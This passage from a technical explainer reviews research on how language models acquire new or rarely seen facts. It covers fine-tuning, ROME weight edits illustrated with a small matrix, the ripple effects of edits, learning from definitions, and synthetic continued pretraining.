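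Gekhman and colleagues think that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. As evidence, they report that when they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model still answered was 61.8% at both stopping points. But this change also removed the new facts from training, so it would have prevented interference between new and old facts too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a later finding that after a model learns new facts, their answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which points towards interference.

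The original experiment used only one model, though Gekhman and colleagues cite a separate study that found similar results with multiple-choice questions and shorter training. A bigger limitation for rare subjects is that "unknown" covers both facts that are missing from the weights and facts that the model has encoded but can't recall. In either case, training has to create a link from the question to the answer.

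A theoretical study suggests that a model needs little training to recall a fact when it already links the subject to that fact. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer, whose frozen MLP already stored a set of facts, to complete lists such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model had to infer the relation and then retrieve the fact. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy, and they prove that the number needed grows very slowly with the number of stored facts. Real models are far more complicated, but the result is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it stored during pretraining.

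### What an edit adds for an unknown person

A weight edit such as ROME, which adds one outer product to an MLP matrix, avoids slow training altogether. To see what it does for a stranger, we can extend the two-fact matrix to four outputs: Honolulu, Florence, politician and poet. It stores a city and an occupation for Obama and for Dante, and the edit adds that Brenda Johnston was born in Florence:

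$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Her vector now returns Florence, and the answers for Obama and Dante are unchanged. But the matrix still returns no occupation for her, because the edit fills only one entry in her column. Pretraining on many texts about her would have filled several. The edit also affects people with similar names. The invented Barack Johnston, with the vector $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, used to get Honolulu at 0.6. He now also gets Florence at 0.8, which makes Florence the top answer for his birthplace.

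The best evidence on whether edits succeed less often for rare facts comes from medicine. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) counted the PubMed papers that mention both the subject and the object of each medical fact. ROME's edits gave the intended answer for 98.0% of facts with fewer than 10 such papers and 98.7% of facts with at least 1,000. When the researchers reworded the question, these rates fell to 68.4% and 72.5%. The medical model BioMedLM was 23% less accurate, in relative terms, on the rare facts than on the common ones before editing, and still 16% less accurate afterwards.

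Even this small disadvantage may not come from rarity itself. Many of the rare facts have several correct objects. For example, hypertension is associated with stroke, heart disease and kidney disease. A model can therefore lose marks for giving a correct answer other than the expected one.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) compares edits on randomly chosen Wikidata subjects, most of them obscure, with edits on subjects of very popular Wikipedia pages. Across four models, 69% to 80% of edits on random subjects passed the checks for inclusion in the tests, compared with 72% to 83% of edits on popular subjects. The checks required more than a successful edit, so these figures only roughly measure how often edits succeed.

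The two groups differed much more in how many related facts the models could supply before the edit. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters could supply the facts needed for 49% of the test questions linked to random subjects and 87% of those linked to popular ones, and an edit does not change this gap.

A model doesn't reliably draw conclusions from an edited fact either. If an edit changes someone's mother, for instance, their siblings should often change too. After ROME edits, the Llama model got 54.3% of such implied facts right for random subjects but only 22.0% for popular ones. This is probably because the model has stored more facts about popular subjects that conflict with the edit, so having no earlier exposure to a subject may even help here. Newer editing methods have not solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports that three methods scored 19% to 26% on implied facts in tests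 on 100 edits to popular subjects. All three scored zero on questions that refer to the edited subject indirectly, such as "Where was Michelle Obama's husband born?" after an edit to Barack Obama's birthplace.

The closest experiment on subjects that are really new to a model comes from *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-2 XL one-sentence definitions of events, television shows and other things that first appeared in 2020 or 2021, after the model was built. In an easy multiple-choice test, the model had to infer, for example, that a horror series called *Dracula* makes people feel scared rather than athletic. It scored 32.9% without the definition, 54.3% after a ROME edit, 62.9% after ordinary training on the definition, and 64.1% with the definition in the prompt.

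Sentences from Wikipedia were much harder. Ordinary training lowered the model's perplexity on the missing words only from 42.8 to 39.4, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 26.6. When the missing words appeared in the definition itself, training lowered perplexity more, from 31.0 to 16.8. The model had mostly learned the words of the definition, and much less of what follows from them. Onoe and colleagues did not run the same test on familiar subjects, so we can't tell from their results how much a lack of earlier exposure contributed. Many of the new subjects, such as *Dracula*, also have familiar names.

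### Rewriting a small set of documents many times

One sentence gives a model very little to learn from. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to give a model the kind of varied text that the web has about famous subjects. They started with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. A version of GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote new passages about how two or three of them were related in that text. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on these passages and tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the original texts.

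| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Trained on the new passages | 56.2% |
| No further training, with a search tool for the originals | 60.4% |
| Trained on the new passages, with the search tool | 62.6% |

Training on the new passages therefore improved the model 80% as much as letting it look things up. Training on the original texts alone made the model slightly worse. Simple rewording helped less than the new passages, and its benefit grew more slowly as Yang and colleagues added text, up to 38 million tokens, where they stopped. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same method and the same 80% figure, so it is not an independent replication.

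Besides varying the wording, the new passages stated connections that the original article only implied. For example, if an article links A to B in one place and B to C in another, a new passage about A and C links them directly. The researchers modeled the process mathematically, treating each such connection as a separate item to memorize. In this model, accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off once the passages cover everything that can be deduced from the source. A curve of this shape closely fit the measured results.

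The source texts were obscure, but the Llama model may have seen some of them in pretraining. GPT-4 answered 51% of the questions without the texts, about twice the rate of guessing, so it may also have added some of its own knowledge to the passages.

### Missing weights or unsuitable text

Training on the original articles didn't help, even though they contained the information the questions tested, but training on richer text about the same material did. The obstacle here was mainly the amount and form of the text. The same seems to hold for people who can't have appeared in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' model correctly answered about twice as many questions about invented people when they mixed practice questions with the biographies as when they added the practice questions afterwards, although the names were equally new in both cases.

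Two results best fit the explanation that the model is missing weights for the subject. PaLM 2-S learns unknown facts slowly, and edits and definitions have narrow effects. In both cases the model seems to lack connections that it has for familiar material. But the model may encode the unknown facts under another key, and a definition is a single sentence, so neither result is enough to tell whether the cause is a lack of earlier exposure or poor training text.

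A direct test would be to train a model, including its MLP weights, on the same invented facts about famous, rare and invented people, in equally varied text. If the model learned the facts about famous people in fewer exposures, or retained them longer, the likely reason would be its existing pathways for those people.
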